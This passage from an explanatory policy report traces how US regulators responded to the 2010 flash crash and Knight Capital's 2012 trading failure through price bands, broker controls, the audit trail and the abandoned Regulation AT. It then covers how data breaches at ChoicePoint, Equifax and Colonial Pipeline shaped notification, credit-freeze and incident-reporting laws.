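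Later changes have both loosened and tightened drug regulation. In 2016 a senior FDA official overruled her staff to approve a muscular dystrophy drug on thin evidence. In December 2022 Congress tightened accelerated approval by letting the FDA require that the confirming trial be under way before a drug goes on sale. Then in 2025 the agency lost an estimated 15% of its employees to cuts, many experienced leaders left, and political appointees overruled staff decisions. None of this required Congress to repeal any part of the 1938 or 1962 laws. An agency short of reviewers can still refuse a drug, but it is less able to tell which drugs to refuse. The FDA's authority to collect user fees expires again at the end of September 2027, so Congress will have to pass another FDA bill or let much of the agency's drug-review budget lapse.

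## Automated trading failures: the 2010 flash crash and Knight Capital

After two failures of automated trading, in May 2010 and August 2012, American regulators wrote new rules under powers they already had, whereas the drug reforms of 1938 and 1962 had needed acts of Congress. The regulators were the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the stock market, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, or contracts to buy or sell something later at a price agreed now. Most of their rules are still in force, but the most intrusive proposal, which would have given CFTC officials access to trading firms' source code, never took effect.

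### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

Stocks had been falling all day on worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to offset possible losses on shares it owned. E-minis are futures on the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The company left the sale to an algorithm with a target of 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute and no limit on price or time.

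Selling under an instruction like that can trigger more selling. If 40,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the algorithm sells 3,600 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume reaches 80,000, the algorithm sells 7,200, even though no new buyers have arrived.

SEC and CFTC staff concluded that something close to this happened. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades within fractions of a second and rarely holds much for long. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms accumulated about 3,300 contracts, less than a twentieth of what the fund company wanted to sell. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 of them, competing with the algorithm for buyers. At 2:45:28, just after the price reached its low, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile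 Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The price rose when trading resumed.

Individual stocks took longer to recover. Firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had set their systems to stop after unusual price moves, and many stopped at once. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that wholesalers, which usually fill small investors' orders themselves, added to the strain by sending most of those orders to the exchanges. With few real bids or offers left, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that dealers had posted without expecting anyone to trade at them. Some shares sold for less than a penny and others for $100,000. Shares of Accenture, a consulting firm, had traded at around $40 but sold for one cent at 2:47:54, according to *“Flash Crash” on May 6, 2010* (2011).

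MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell nearly 1,000 points before closing 348 points down. By about 3 p.m. most prices had returned close to their level before the plunge. The exchanges then cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% away from the stock's price at 2:40 p.m., but an investor who had sold at a 59% loss got nothing back.

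### The dispute over the cause

The CFTC and SEC published the first official account, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), twelve days after the crash. Their final joint report, published on 30 September, treated the large sale as the trigger and described two failures of liquidity (the ready supply of buyers and sellers), first in the E-mini and then in individual stocks.

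Economists led by Andrei Kirilenko, then at the CFTC, examined the E-mini trades account by account. They found that high-frequency traders did not start the crash and traded on 6 May much as they had on the three days before. These traders normally keep their holdings near a target and trade aggressively just as the price is about to move. Under heavy selling, this behaviour made the crash worse. The firms bought from the big seller, then sold into the same falling market, and for a while traded contracts rapidly among themselves in what the economists called a "hot potato" effect. The finding complicates the case for banning misbehaving software, because the software was behaving as it normally did.

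The exchange's operator, CME Group, objected to the official emphasis on one order. The order's 75,000 contracts made up about 1.3% of that day's E-mini volume, and the joint report's figures show that the algorithm sold more than half of them after the price hit bottom. CME Group pointed out that Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture kept falling after the futures turned upward, which suggests that the stock market had separate problems. Nanex, a market-data firm, put far more blame on high-frequency traders than on the fund company.

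In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader who had placed large sell orders that he meant to cancel before anyone accepted them, a practice known as spoofing. He pleaded guilty the following year. The 2010 report had not mentioned him, and he had used similar methods on many other days without a crash, so he was probably no more than a contributing cause. The large sale remains the most plausible trigger, but it doesn't by itself explain why the market was so fragile. Sixteen years later there is still no agreed account of the crash.

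### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, handled about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. Its failure on 1 August 2012 had a much clearer cause than the flash crash. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) sets out that cause in detail.

Knight's router was a program that split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, an old feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once they had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

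In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. It reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and switched on Power Peg. Without its counter, the program kept sending child orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. Knight made about 4 million trades in 154 stocks from 212 customer orders. It ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

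Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails about the router with the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not linked that limit to the software that sent the orders. While staff looked for the fault, they left the router connected to the market and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off Power Peg on those as well.

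Knight first estimated its loss at $440 million, and the SEC later put it at more than $460 million. The loss pushed the firm "to the edge of bankruptcy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). A group of investors rescued the firm within days, and it merged with a rival, Getco, the next year.

The market access rule, described below, was meant to prevent this kind of failure and had already applied to Knight since July 2011. Knight's compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule, but it never considered that the router might malfunction. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. Knight fixed that fault without checking whether other systems could send bad orders. In his yearly certificate, the chief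 executive stated only that Knight had "processes" for complying, not that it complied.

Knight settled in October 2013 for $12 million, without admitting or denying the findings. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* identifies this as the SEC's first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was less than 3% of the trading loss, so it probably added little to what other brokers had already learned from Knight's near-collapse. But the case established that the SEC would treat careless software deployment as a violation in itself.

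### Price limits

Regulators acted before the final report on the flash crash was published. Five days after the crash, the SEC's chair, Mary Schapiro, told Congress that the disappearance of meaningful prices was "unacceptable". On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a pilot of circuit breakers for single stocks. If a large company's share price moved 10% within five minutes, all exchanges paused trading in the stock for five minutes. When the final report came out, Schapiro said it "reaffirms the importance" of steps the SEC had already taken (ThinkAdvisor, *Schapiro Kanjorski Comment on Flash Crash Report*, 2010).

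The pilot's breaker tripped only after a bad trade had happened, and a single mistaken trade could halt a healthy stock, as happened with Washington Post shares within a week. The exchanges therefore proposed a replacement in April 2011, limit up-limit down, which blocks trades outside a moving price band. The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012 and made it permanent in April 2019.

According to the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), the price band is set around a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band extends 5% above and below that price for the largest companies and busier exchange-traded funds priced above $3, and 10% for most other shares above $3.

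Suppose a large company's reference price is $25.00. The band extends 5%, or $1.25, on either side, from $23.75 to $26.25. If the average price slips to $24.80, the band doesn't move, because the reference price changes only when the new one differs by at least 1%, or 25 cents here. If the average falls to $24.60, the reference price changes, 5% is now $1.23, and the band runs from $23.37 to $25.83. The price can therefore keep falling gradually without hitting the lower limit, as it would in a sudden fall.

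If the band is still at $23.75 and selling pushes the lowest offer down to that price, the stock enters a "limit state" for 15 seconds. If buyers take the offer or the seller withdraws it, trading continues. If neither happens, trading in the stock stops for five minutes. Under these limits, a stock with a reference price of $40 could not have traded below $38, let alone at a penny. The limits double from 5% to 10% for the last 25 minutes of the day.

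There were 97,195 limit states and 10,763 trading pauses in 2025, an average of 43 pauses per trading day. So about eight in nine limit states ended without a pause.

Separate circuit breakers halt the whole market. Exchanges introduced them after the crash of October 1987, but the fall on 6 May 2010 was not large enough to trip them. The SEC approved lower thresholds in 2012, at falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. The 7% breaker tripped on four days in March 2020, and the breakers became permanent in 2022.

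The SEC has since expanded price bands while otherwise cutting rules. In June 2026 it proposed scrapping a 2005 rule that stops trading venues from filling orders at prices worse than the best one on offer, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Proposes Eliminating Equities Trade-Through Rule* (2026). In August, the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) extended price bands to overnight trading. The overnight bands are generally 20% wide on each side, with no automatic pauses, and are due to start on 6 December 2026. The SEC invited public comments on the plan and received none.

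### Duties on brokers and exchanges

Some brokers used to let fast-trading clients send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The SEC proposed the market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. The rule requires brokers to have automatic controls that reject an order before it reaches the exchange if the order looks mistaken or would put the client or the firm over a preset financial limit. Brokers must also review their controls every year, and their chief executives must certify them.

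The rule remains in force, and the SEC has used it against much larger firms than Knight. In 2016 Merrill Lynch paid $12.5 million under the rule. One of its controls had capped orders at 5 million shares for a stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", and an examiner has to check the actual numbers to tell whether they are.

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in November 2014, after Knight's failure and several exchange breakdowns, to replace a voluntary inspection scheme. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and the larger private trading venues to test their systems, keep backups in a different location, and tell the SEC promptly about serious failures and intrusions, with written notice within 24 hours. In 2024 the owner of the New York Stock Exchange paid $10 million for not reporting an intrusion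 in time.

Regulation SCI does not cover brokers such as Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed extending it to the largest brokers, but PolicyRisk's *SEC Shelves 2022-2023 Rule Proposals for Now* reports that the agency dropped that plan in June 2025, along with other unfinished proposals from 2022 and 2023. The regulation's original requirements stayed in place.

### The audit trail

Regulators took almost five months to reconstruct one afternoon of trading, partly because each market kept its own records in its own format. Twenty days after the crash, the SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail, a single database that would track every order in American stocks and options from start to finish. The SEC adopted the requirement as Rule 613 in 2012.

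The exchanges had to build the system together, and they took twelve years. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) dates the approval of their plan to 2016 and full operation to July 2024. The SEC had expected running costs of about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. One reason is that planners had allowed for 58 billion records a day, but in 2024 the system took in roughly 600 billion per trading day, or 154 trillion over the year. Cost-cutting brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

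The original design also linked trades to named customers. Brokers and some politicians objected that this would give the government, and possibly hackers, a record of every citizen's investments. The SEC let the exchanges leave out social security numbers in 2020 and Americans' names and addresses in 2025. In January 2026 it allowed them to delete the names already collected.

In November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Firms would still report substantially the same trade data, but directly to the SEC, and Congress would pay for the system out of the federal budget. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) lists Nasdaq, Citadel and SIFMA, the main securities industry association, among those who had supported public funding. SIFMA blames the present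 arrangement for "significant cost overruns" in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Comments are due by 25 January 2027. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chairman Atkins (2026) expected the changeover to last until late 2027.

### Regulation AT

The CFTC tried to go further in November 2015, when it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Trading firms, brokers and exchanges would all need risk controls on automated orders. Firms trading only their own money through a direct electronic connection would have to register with the CFTC and keep their source code where the CFTC and the Department of Justice could inspect it without a subpoena.

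Firms accepted much of the first part, since most of them already had such controls, but they fought the third. A trading firm's code contains its strategies, and anyone who obtained a copy could use them or trade against them. J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a commissioner at the CFTC, argued that the government should need a subpoena to see the code. In November 2016 the agency offered a compromise that would require fewer firms to register and a vote of the commissioners before staff could see any code. Giancarlo voted against that too, and he became head of the agency in 2017.

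The CFTC withdrew the proposal in June 2020 and adopted a short set of principles instead that December. They require futures exchanges to have rules to prevent disruption by electronic trading, apply controls to orders before they execute, and tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles kept the first part of Regulation AT in a looser form but dropped registration and code access.

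Part of the explanation is whether the firms that had to comply with a measure also benefited from it. Price bands leave exchanges with fewer trades to cancel and fewer disputes about which ones to cancel. A broker benefits from a control that stops its own software from bankrupting it. But firms would have gained nothing from giving the regulator access to their source code, and registration would have covered companies that had never dealt with the regulator and had strong reasons to avoid it.

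Officials could also adopt narrow controls without settling what had caused the crash. A price band stops a trade at a penny a share whether the cause is a mutual fund, a spoofer or old code on a server, and officials can check that it works without reading anyone's software. (AI companies made a similar choice in 2026 when they placed technical limits on their agents.) Source-code access makes sense mainly if inspectors can find a dangerous fault by reading the code. At Knight, they would have had to notice that one of eight servers was running the wrong version.

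The timing of Regulation AT may have mattered as much as its content. It was proposed more than five years after the flash crash, when few people outside the industry were still paying attention, and the administration changed before the CFTC could finish it. Registration can work politically, as Europe shows. Germany has required high-frequency firms to hold licences since 2013, and European rules that took effect in 2018 require them to obtain authorisation. The American proposal, however, tied registration to a far more unpopular demand.

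### Whether the controls worked

On 24 August 2015, share prices around the world fell on fears about China's economy. The Dow dropped nearly 1,100 points within minutes of the opening. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 stocks and funds that day, an average of almost three each.

Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds. The price of such a fund normally stays close to the value of the shares it holds because professional traders buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. That morning many of the shares had not opened or had stopped trading, so the traders could not tell what the funds were worth or hedge their purchases, and many withdrew. Fund prices then fell much further than the shares they held. At one point a fund holding the S&P 500 companies in equal amounts was down more than 40%. Halting a stock protects anyone about to sell it at an absurd price, but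 it also removes information that other traders need. Regulators had designed the bands one stock at a time and had not allowed for this effect.

The exchanges changed the rules for reopening a stock after a halt and for setting the first reference price of the day. These were repairs to the system, and nobody influential proposed abandoning it.

Price bands can also fail because of faulty software. In June 2024 an error in the system that publishes them contributed to trades in Berkshire Hathaway's class A shares at $185.10, when the real price was above $600,000. Exchanges halted dozens of stocks and cancelled the Berkshire trades.

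Controls on orders have a similarly mixed record. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it, but the rest went through to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. British regulators fined the bank £61.6 million. Better controls would have blocked the whole order, but without any controls the bank might have lost as much as Knight did, or far more.

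In a submission for the LULD Plan, the exchanges say that price bands have reduced the harm from sudden price moves and mistaken trades. They run the system, so they could be expected to defend it, but the claim is probably right. There has been no repeat of an afternoon in which hundreds of securities traded at nonsensical prices. But no one can observe how the market would have behaved without the bands, and trading firms improved their own safeguards over the same years.

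### Lasting rules without any deaths

By the standard set out in the first section, these cases should have produced weak reform, because nobody died and the people who lost money had little claim on public sympathy. The losers on 6 May 2010 were mostly investors whose orders had executed at terrible prices, and the exchanges cancelled the worst of those trades. Knight's loss fell on its shareholders.

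The SEC and CFTC already had the authority to act, so they did not need public anger to get a bill through Congress. The SEC had drafted the market access rule before the flash crash, and the futures exchange's five-second pause had just shown that briefly stopping trading could work. The firms that pay for the controls also benefit from them.

| Rule | After one year | After five years | After ten years |
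|---|---|---|---|
| Single-stock limits (June 2010) | Pilot circuit breakers | Price bands, still a pilot | Permanent price bands |
| Market access rule (November 2010) | Largely in force | In force | In force |
| Consolidated audit trail (July 2012) | No agreed plan | Plan approved, nothing reported | Partly working |
| Regulation SCI (November 2014) | Newly in force | In force | In force |
| Regulation AT (proposed November 2015) | Revised, not adopted | Withdrawn | Only the principles of 2020 |

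The price limits, the market access rule and Regulation SCI count as durable reforms because all three have outlasted several changes of party in the White House. The audit trail is a partial reform, since it lost its customer names less than two years after it became fully operational. If the SEC takes it over, it will need money from Congress every year, and a future Congress that dislikes it could weaken it by withholding that money, without repealing anything.

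## Data breaches: ChoicePoint and Equifax

After the flash crash, regulators could write new rules within weeks because they already supervised the firms involved. No American agency supervised the security of personal data in general, so the response to large data breaches came mostly from state legislatures. Between 2003 and 2018, all fifty states passed laws requiring companies to tell people when someone has stolen their data. Congress considered national versions for years without passing one, even after attackers copied records on about 147 million people from the credit bureau Equifax in 2017.

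### ChoicePoint's letters

ChoicePoint, a company in Georgia, collected personal records and sold them to employers, insurers and government agencies. *Federal Security Breach Notifications* (Regan, 2009) puts its holdings at about 19 billion records. In October 2004 the company discovered that identity thieves had posed as legitimate businesses, signed up as customers and bought data from it.

In February 2005 ChoicePoint sent about 35,000 letters warning people of the breach, according to ABC News' *ChoicePoint Fraud Illustrates Identity Threat*. It wrote to Californians first because only California required it to. According to the privacy blog TeachPrivacy, other states wanted their residents warned too, and ChoicePoint agreed to write to another 110,000 people.

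A data breach causes no visible damage, so outsiders seldom learn of one until the company announces it. California's notification law therefore turned incidents that would otherwise have stayed private into focusing events. The ChoicePoint breach only partly met Birkland's condition about surprise, because the company had known about it for four months before announcing it.

California's disclosure law passed partly because of luck. In spring 2002, someone broke into the state's payroll database, which held records on about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. A working version of *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, by Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, quotes Joe Simitian, who co-introduced the bill. He attributed its success partly to a spelling error, a news story on page three and "the intellectual quirks of a lame-duck Senator". The law took effect in July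 2003.

After ChoicePoint's letters, dozens of other companies and institutions announced breaches, and Congress held at least four hearings in 2005. States moved faster than Congress. Breach-notification laws took effect in eight more states that year and in 19 in 2006, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009. Alabama and South Dakota were the last to pass one, in 2018. American states commonly copy one another's laws, because legislators are wary of an untried law but find it hard to resist one that most neighbouring states already have.

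The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, fined ChoicePoint $10 million in 2006 and made it pay $5 million to victims. The agency counted more than 163,000 people affected and at least 800 cases of identity theft. TeachPrivacy doubted the settlement would have been possible without California's law, because the FTC might otherwise never have heard of the fraud.

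### How a notification duty works

State laws differ in their details but contain the same main parts. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compares them.

| Part of the duty | California's original law | Variations elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unauthorised person has acquired personal data, or the company reasonably believes so | Harm to the people concerned must also be likely |
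| Deadline | "the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay" | A fixed limit, such as 45, 60 or 90 days |
| Recipient | Affected residents of the state | Also the attorney general or the credit bureaus |
| Exemptions | Encrypted data; a delay if the police need one | Breaches that the company judges to be low-risk |
| Penalty | Lawsuits by injured customers | Fines, capped at $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida |

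The customer's home state determines which law applies. A shop in Oregon that loses records on customers in Vermont and Minnesota must follow both states' laws. It must write to its Vermont customers within 45 days and tell Vermont's attorney general sooner. Minnesota sets no fixed deadline for telling customers, but the shop must tell the credit bureaus within two days.

Supporters expected that people who knew about a breach could watch their accounts or block new loans in their name, and that companies would spend more on security to avoid having to send the letters. Neither effect is guaranteed. Under the low-risk exemption, the company makes the first judgment about harm, and it would usually prefer to keep quiet.

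### Whether the laws reduced identity theft

Romanosky and colleagues tested the laws with complaints that victims had filed with the FTC between 2002 and 2009. They divided the eight years into half-years, which gave them 800 observations across the 50 states. Their model can be written as:

log(identity theft reports) = state effect + period effect + β × law + controls

The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, such as Arizona and North Dakota, and the period effect accounts for anything that changed nationwide. "Law" is 1 once a state's law is in force and 0 before. The controls include income, unemployment, population and other fraud complaints. If reports rose by 14% in a state with a new law and by 20% in otherwise similar states without one, the estimated effect of the law would be a reduction of roughly 6 percentage points.

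The estimated fall was about 5.7% in the working version (β = −0.057, 95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%) and 6.1% in the version published in 2011. An earlier analysis, which ended in 2007, had found a fall of only 2%, according to the security writer Schneier in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*.

Romanosky and colleagues describe the result as a fall in breach-related identity theft, but the complaints they counted covered identity theft from every source, including stolen wallets and post. By their figures, breaches account for at most 35% of cases whose cause is known. If that share holds generally, a 5.7% fall in the total would require breach-related theft to fall by at least 16%. That is a large effect for a notification letter, which is a reason to suspect that something else contributed.

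The complaint data have weaknesses too. Many victims never report the crime, and news about a breach may prompt more of them to do so, which would hide some of the laws' benefit. National companies may also have improved their security everywhere once a few states had laws, so comparing states would understate the laws' effect. When the researchers used the rate per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm, the estimated fall was about 4% and only marginally significant. Stricter laws were no more effective than weaker ones.

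Kesari later used a different method to study about twenty years of complaints. For each state that adopted a rule, he compared subsequent complaints with those in a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the rule. The basic duty to notify was associated with a 5.6% fall in complaints. Requiring companies to tell a state regulator as well was associated with a 9.6% fall, and covering encrypted data with an 11.5% fall. Complaints rose by 4.9% where companies had to announce even low-risk breaches. Kesari suggests that companies allowed to skip low-risk notices have to investigate first, and that the investigations improve their security. An earlier study by Sullivan and Maniff found the opposite on both encryption and low-risk breaches.

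Greenwood and Vaaler (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, found no reduction in the number or size of breaches and no lasting reduction in misuse of the data. They consider their estimates precise enough to count as evidence of no effect, which they attribute to inconsistent state standards and poor public information. Overall, a small reduction in identity theft is plausible, but the case that notification made companies much safer is weak.

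### What happened at Equifax

Equifax is one of three large companies that keep credit records on most American adults, few of whom chose to deal with it. In March 2017 the developers of Apache Struts, a widely used set of web tools, published a fix for a serious flaw. Equifax failed to install it on the site where consumers dispute errors in their records. Congressional investigators, quoted in IT World Canada's *Congress report*, found that the company's systems remained vulnerable for 145 days.

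Attackers got in that May, and Equifax did not notice until the end of July. Equipment for inspecting network traffic was not working because a security certificate had expired. The attackers also found stored passwords and used them to reach databases unrelated to disputes. Exploiting these failures did not require an especially clever attacker. GAO's *Actions Taken by Equifax and Federal Agencies* (2018), a report by Congress's audit office, groups the failures under identifying flaws, detecting intruders, separating databases and managing data.

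Equifax disclosed the breach to the public on 7 September. Its chief executive retired that month, then testified at four congressional hearings in three days. Republican staff on the House Oversight Committee spent 14 months reviewing 122,000 pages of documents. *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (House Oversight Committee, 2018) summarises their finding that the breach was "entirely preventable".

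CBS News reported that no federal agency had announced any enforcement action by the first anniversary of the Equifax breach. Equifax had, however, signed a consent order with eight states. The headline of *Equifax Data Breach, One Year Later* (Fleishman, 2018) included the words "No Real Changes".

In the main settlement, reached in July 2019, Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million, and up to $700 million, to federal agencies, states and consumers. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash. The settlement set aside $31 million for those payments, enough to pay the full amount to 248,000 people, or about one in 600 of those affected. Far more people applied, so each received much less than $125.

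### The free credit freeze

A credit freeze stops lenders from seeing a person's credit report, so a thief cannot easily open a new account in that person's name. It does not protect existing accounts. Several states had freeze laws before 2005. After the Equifax breach, many people were paying credit bureaus about $10 for a freeze to protect themselves from a credit bureau's mistake, so making freezes free was an obvious small remedy for Congress.

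In May 2018 Congress made credit freezes free nationwide as part of a law that mainly relaxed the Dodd-Frank Act for smaller banks. Kesari notes that consumer groups worried the national rule would override stronger state ones. Free freezes began that September and remain in force. They help people limit the damage from a breach but do not require any company to prevent one.

The FTC, which already had power over credit bureaus, proposed stricter security rules for non-bank financial companies in 2019 and adopted them in 2021. The rules require measures such as encryption and a named person in charge of security. But the FTC generally could not fine a company for a first violation of those rules, and GAO (2019) recommended that Congress consider changing that.

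### Why no general law passed

Most people whose data leaks never suffer a loss they can trace. The ChoicePoint breach led to 800 known cases of identity theft, equal to about 0.5% of the number of people affected. Victims often discover the crime months or years later, when the same data may have leaked from several companies. After the Equifax breach, which exposed 147 million people, American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military, and no sign emerged that anyone had sold the records to ordinary criminals. A senator could not easily find a constituent whom this particular breach had ruined.

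Both business groups and consumer groups said they wanted a national law. They disagreed over preemption, meaning whether a federal law would override state ones. Companies wanted one national standard in place of fifty. Consumer groups and state attorneys general wanted a federal minimum that states could exceed. Data brokers were already backing a weak national law in 2006, and in 2018 Representative Luetkemeyer introduced a bill for financial firms that, according to EPIC's *Government Report on One Year Anniversary of Equifax Breach Finds No Action* (2018), would have overridden stronger state laws. Each side preferred the existing state laws to the other's bill. (State AI laws have since raised the same dispute.)

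The third obstacle was disagreement over private lawsuits. Consumer groups argue that there are too few regulators to pursue most breaches, so victims need a right to sue. Business groups reply that lawyers would bring huge class actions over breaches that harmed hardly anyone. In 2022 a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2, with compromises on both preemption and lawsuits. The full House never voted on it, largely because Californians objected to losing parts of their own law.

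State laws also reduced the pressure for a federal one. When Equifax announced its breach, 48 states already required companies to disclose breaches, so legislators could no longer offer notification as the answer. That left them the harder job of deciding how secure a company's systems must be, who would inspect them and how large the penalties for failure should be. Senator Elizabeth Warren co-sponsored a bill with automatic fines that would have cost Equifax at least $1.5 billion, but it had little support outside her party. Before legislators could negotiate a compromise, Marriott announced a breach affecting up to 500 million guests, and the hearings moved on to that.

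### What companies did afterwards

Share prices give companies only a mild reason to improve. One study that Romanosky and colleagues cite found that share prices fell by an average of 0.6% on the day a breach was announced, but the effect soon disappeared. Another found that sales at breached companies grew faster over the next year than at similar companies without a breach. The retailer TJX spent $178 million on a breach involving over 47 million customer records and reported a 47% rise in quarterly profit a year later. ChoicePoint's fines and fees came to $26 million, and the owner of LexisNexis bought the company in 2008.

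Equifax was hit harder. Its shares lost about a third of their value within two weeks and took roughly two years to recover. It hired a new security chief and rebuilt its systems, which it said cost $1.5 billion. The spending was partly compulsory, because the settlement required Equifax to spend at least $1 billion on security over five years. Few breaches cost nearly as much, so Equifax's experience is a poor guide to what other companies do.

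Disclosure duties gave security staff more influence. *Security-Breach Notification Laws* (Schneier, 2007) quotes a summary of interviews with corporate security chiefs, who said the duties had helped them bring in access controls, audits and encryption. They also said that breaches at other companies kept their colleagues interested in security. The chiefs had an interest in saying so, but their account is believable because having to tell every customer about a breach is a strong argument in a budget meeting.

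Whether such changes last is much less certain. ChoicePoint is the best-documented case, and a discouraging one. Its 2006 settlement required a full security programme, with outside audits every other year until 2026. In April 2008, about two years into the order, the company switched off a tool that monitored access to one of its databases and did not notice for four months. An intruder reached data on 13,750 people. The FTC brought a second case, and ChoicePoint had to pay $275,000 and report more often. The FTC would have had a weaker case without the 2006 order.

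### Colonial Pipeline and the 2022 reporting law

In May 2021, criminals locked the computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries nearly half the fuel used on the American east coast, and demanded a ransom. The company shut the pipeline for several days. Drivers queued for petrol, and some stations ran out. Five months earlier, a private security firm had revealed that Russian spies had entered government networks through software made by SolarWinds. Officials learned of that attack largely because the firm chose to tell them.

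The Transportation Security Administration already regulated pipelines, so within three weeks of the Colonial attack it was able to order operators to report cyber incidents. It later renewed the order. Requiring reports from other industries took an act of Congress. According to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026), fears of Russian cyberattacks after the invasion of Ukraine helped Congress pass the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in March 2022.

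The act covers organisations in fields such as energy, health care and transport. They must report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), not to customers, so that it can warn other likely targets, which is why the deadline is much shorter than in state laws. The act also restricts the use of reports as evidence in lawsuits, so it avoided the argument that had stopped broader bills.

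None of these duties applies until CISA issues a final rule, so most private companies can still choose whether to tell CISA about an attack. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations, many of which asked for a narrower scope and fewer overlaps with other agencies' rules. CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and a shutdown of its parent department delayed the rule further. In September 2026, *US* (Poireault, 2026) still described key details as uncertain. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October, and the law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* that they could still lobby for changes. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the rule was still pending on 10 November.

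### Whether repeated breaches numb the public

A common view is that people stop caring after repeated breach notices. Others think each breach adds to a sense that the government must act. Both could be right, because the first view is mainly about individuals and the second is about legislatures.

Plenty of evidence shows that individuals do little after a breach notice. In an FTC survey, 44% of identity theft victims had ignored a breach letter. Fewer than 10% of the people ChoicePoint notified accepted its offer of free credit monitoring. ChoicePoint was the first breach to become national news, so those people were very unlikely to be tired of such letters. Indifference, or a sensible guess that the risk was small, explains the low uptake better than fatigue.

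Romanosky and colleagues suggest that people became desensitised, because breach disclosure laws seemed to work best in their first year. The estimated fall in identity theft was 3.1% one year after a law took effect and 2.4% from eighteen months on. Only the first estimate was statistically significant, but the two are too close to show that the effect weakened. Surveying the same people through a series of breaches would give better evidence.

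Legislatures kept responding as breaches recurred. States passed and amended notification laws for fifteen years, and California added a right to fixed damages for some breaches in 2018. Two shocks within five months preceded the 2022 act. Australia's parliament raised the maximum fines for privacy violations within months of the 2022 breaches at Optus and Medibank. But the repeated incidents were not the only cause. If harm were driving the state laws, states with more identity theft would probably have passed them sooner, but they did not, and many states copied their neighbours.

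Repeated breaches seem to have helped when a narrow measure was ready and the main industries could accept it. They did little for general privacy bills, since each new breach gave both sides another example to cite but no reason to concede.

### The yardstick applied

| | State notification laws | Free credit freezes (2018) | Federal incident reporting (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was a proposal ready? | Yes, California's law | Yes, with a banking bill to carry it | Yes, a federal commission had proposed one in 2020 |
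| Were the victims visible? | Barely | Many people, but little traceable harm | Yes, drivers without fuel |
| Did an agency have authority? | Not to require notices | Not to make freezes free | Only in some industries |
| Who gained from keeping the rule? | State attorneys general, security staff and sellers of credit monitoring | Consumers, at the credit bureaus' expense | CISA and likely targets |
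| What was left after one, five and ten years? | 9 states at the end of 2005, 45 at the end of 2009, 47 in 2015 | In force after one and five years | No duty in force after one year or four |

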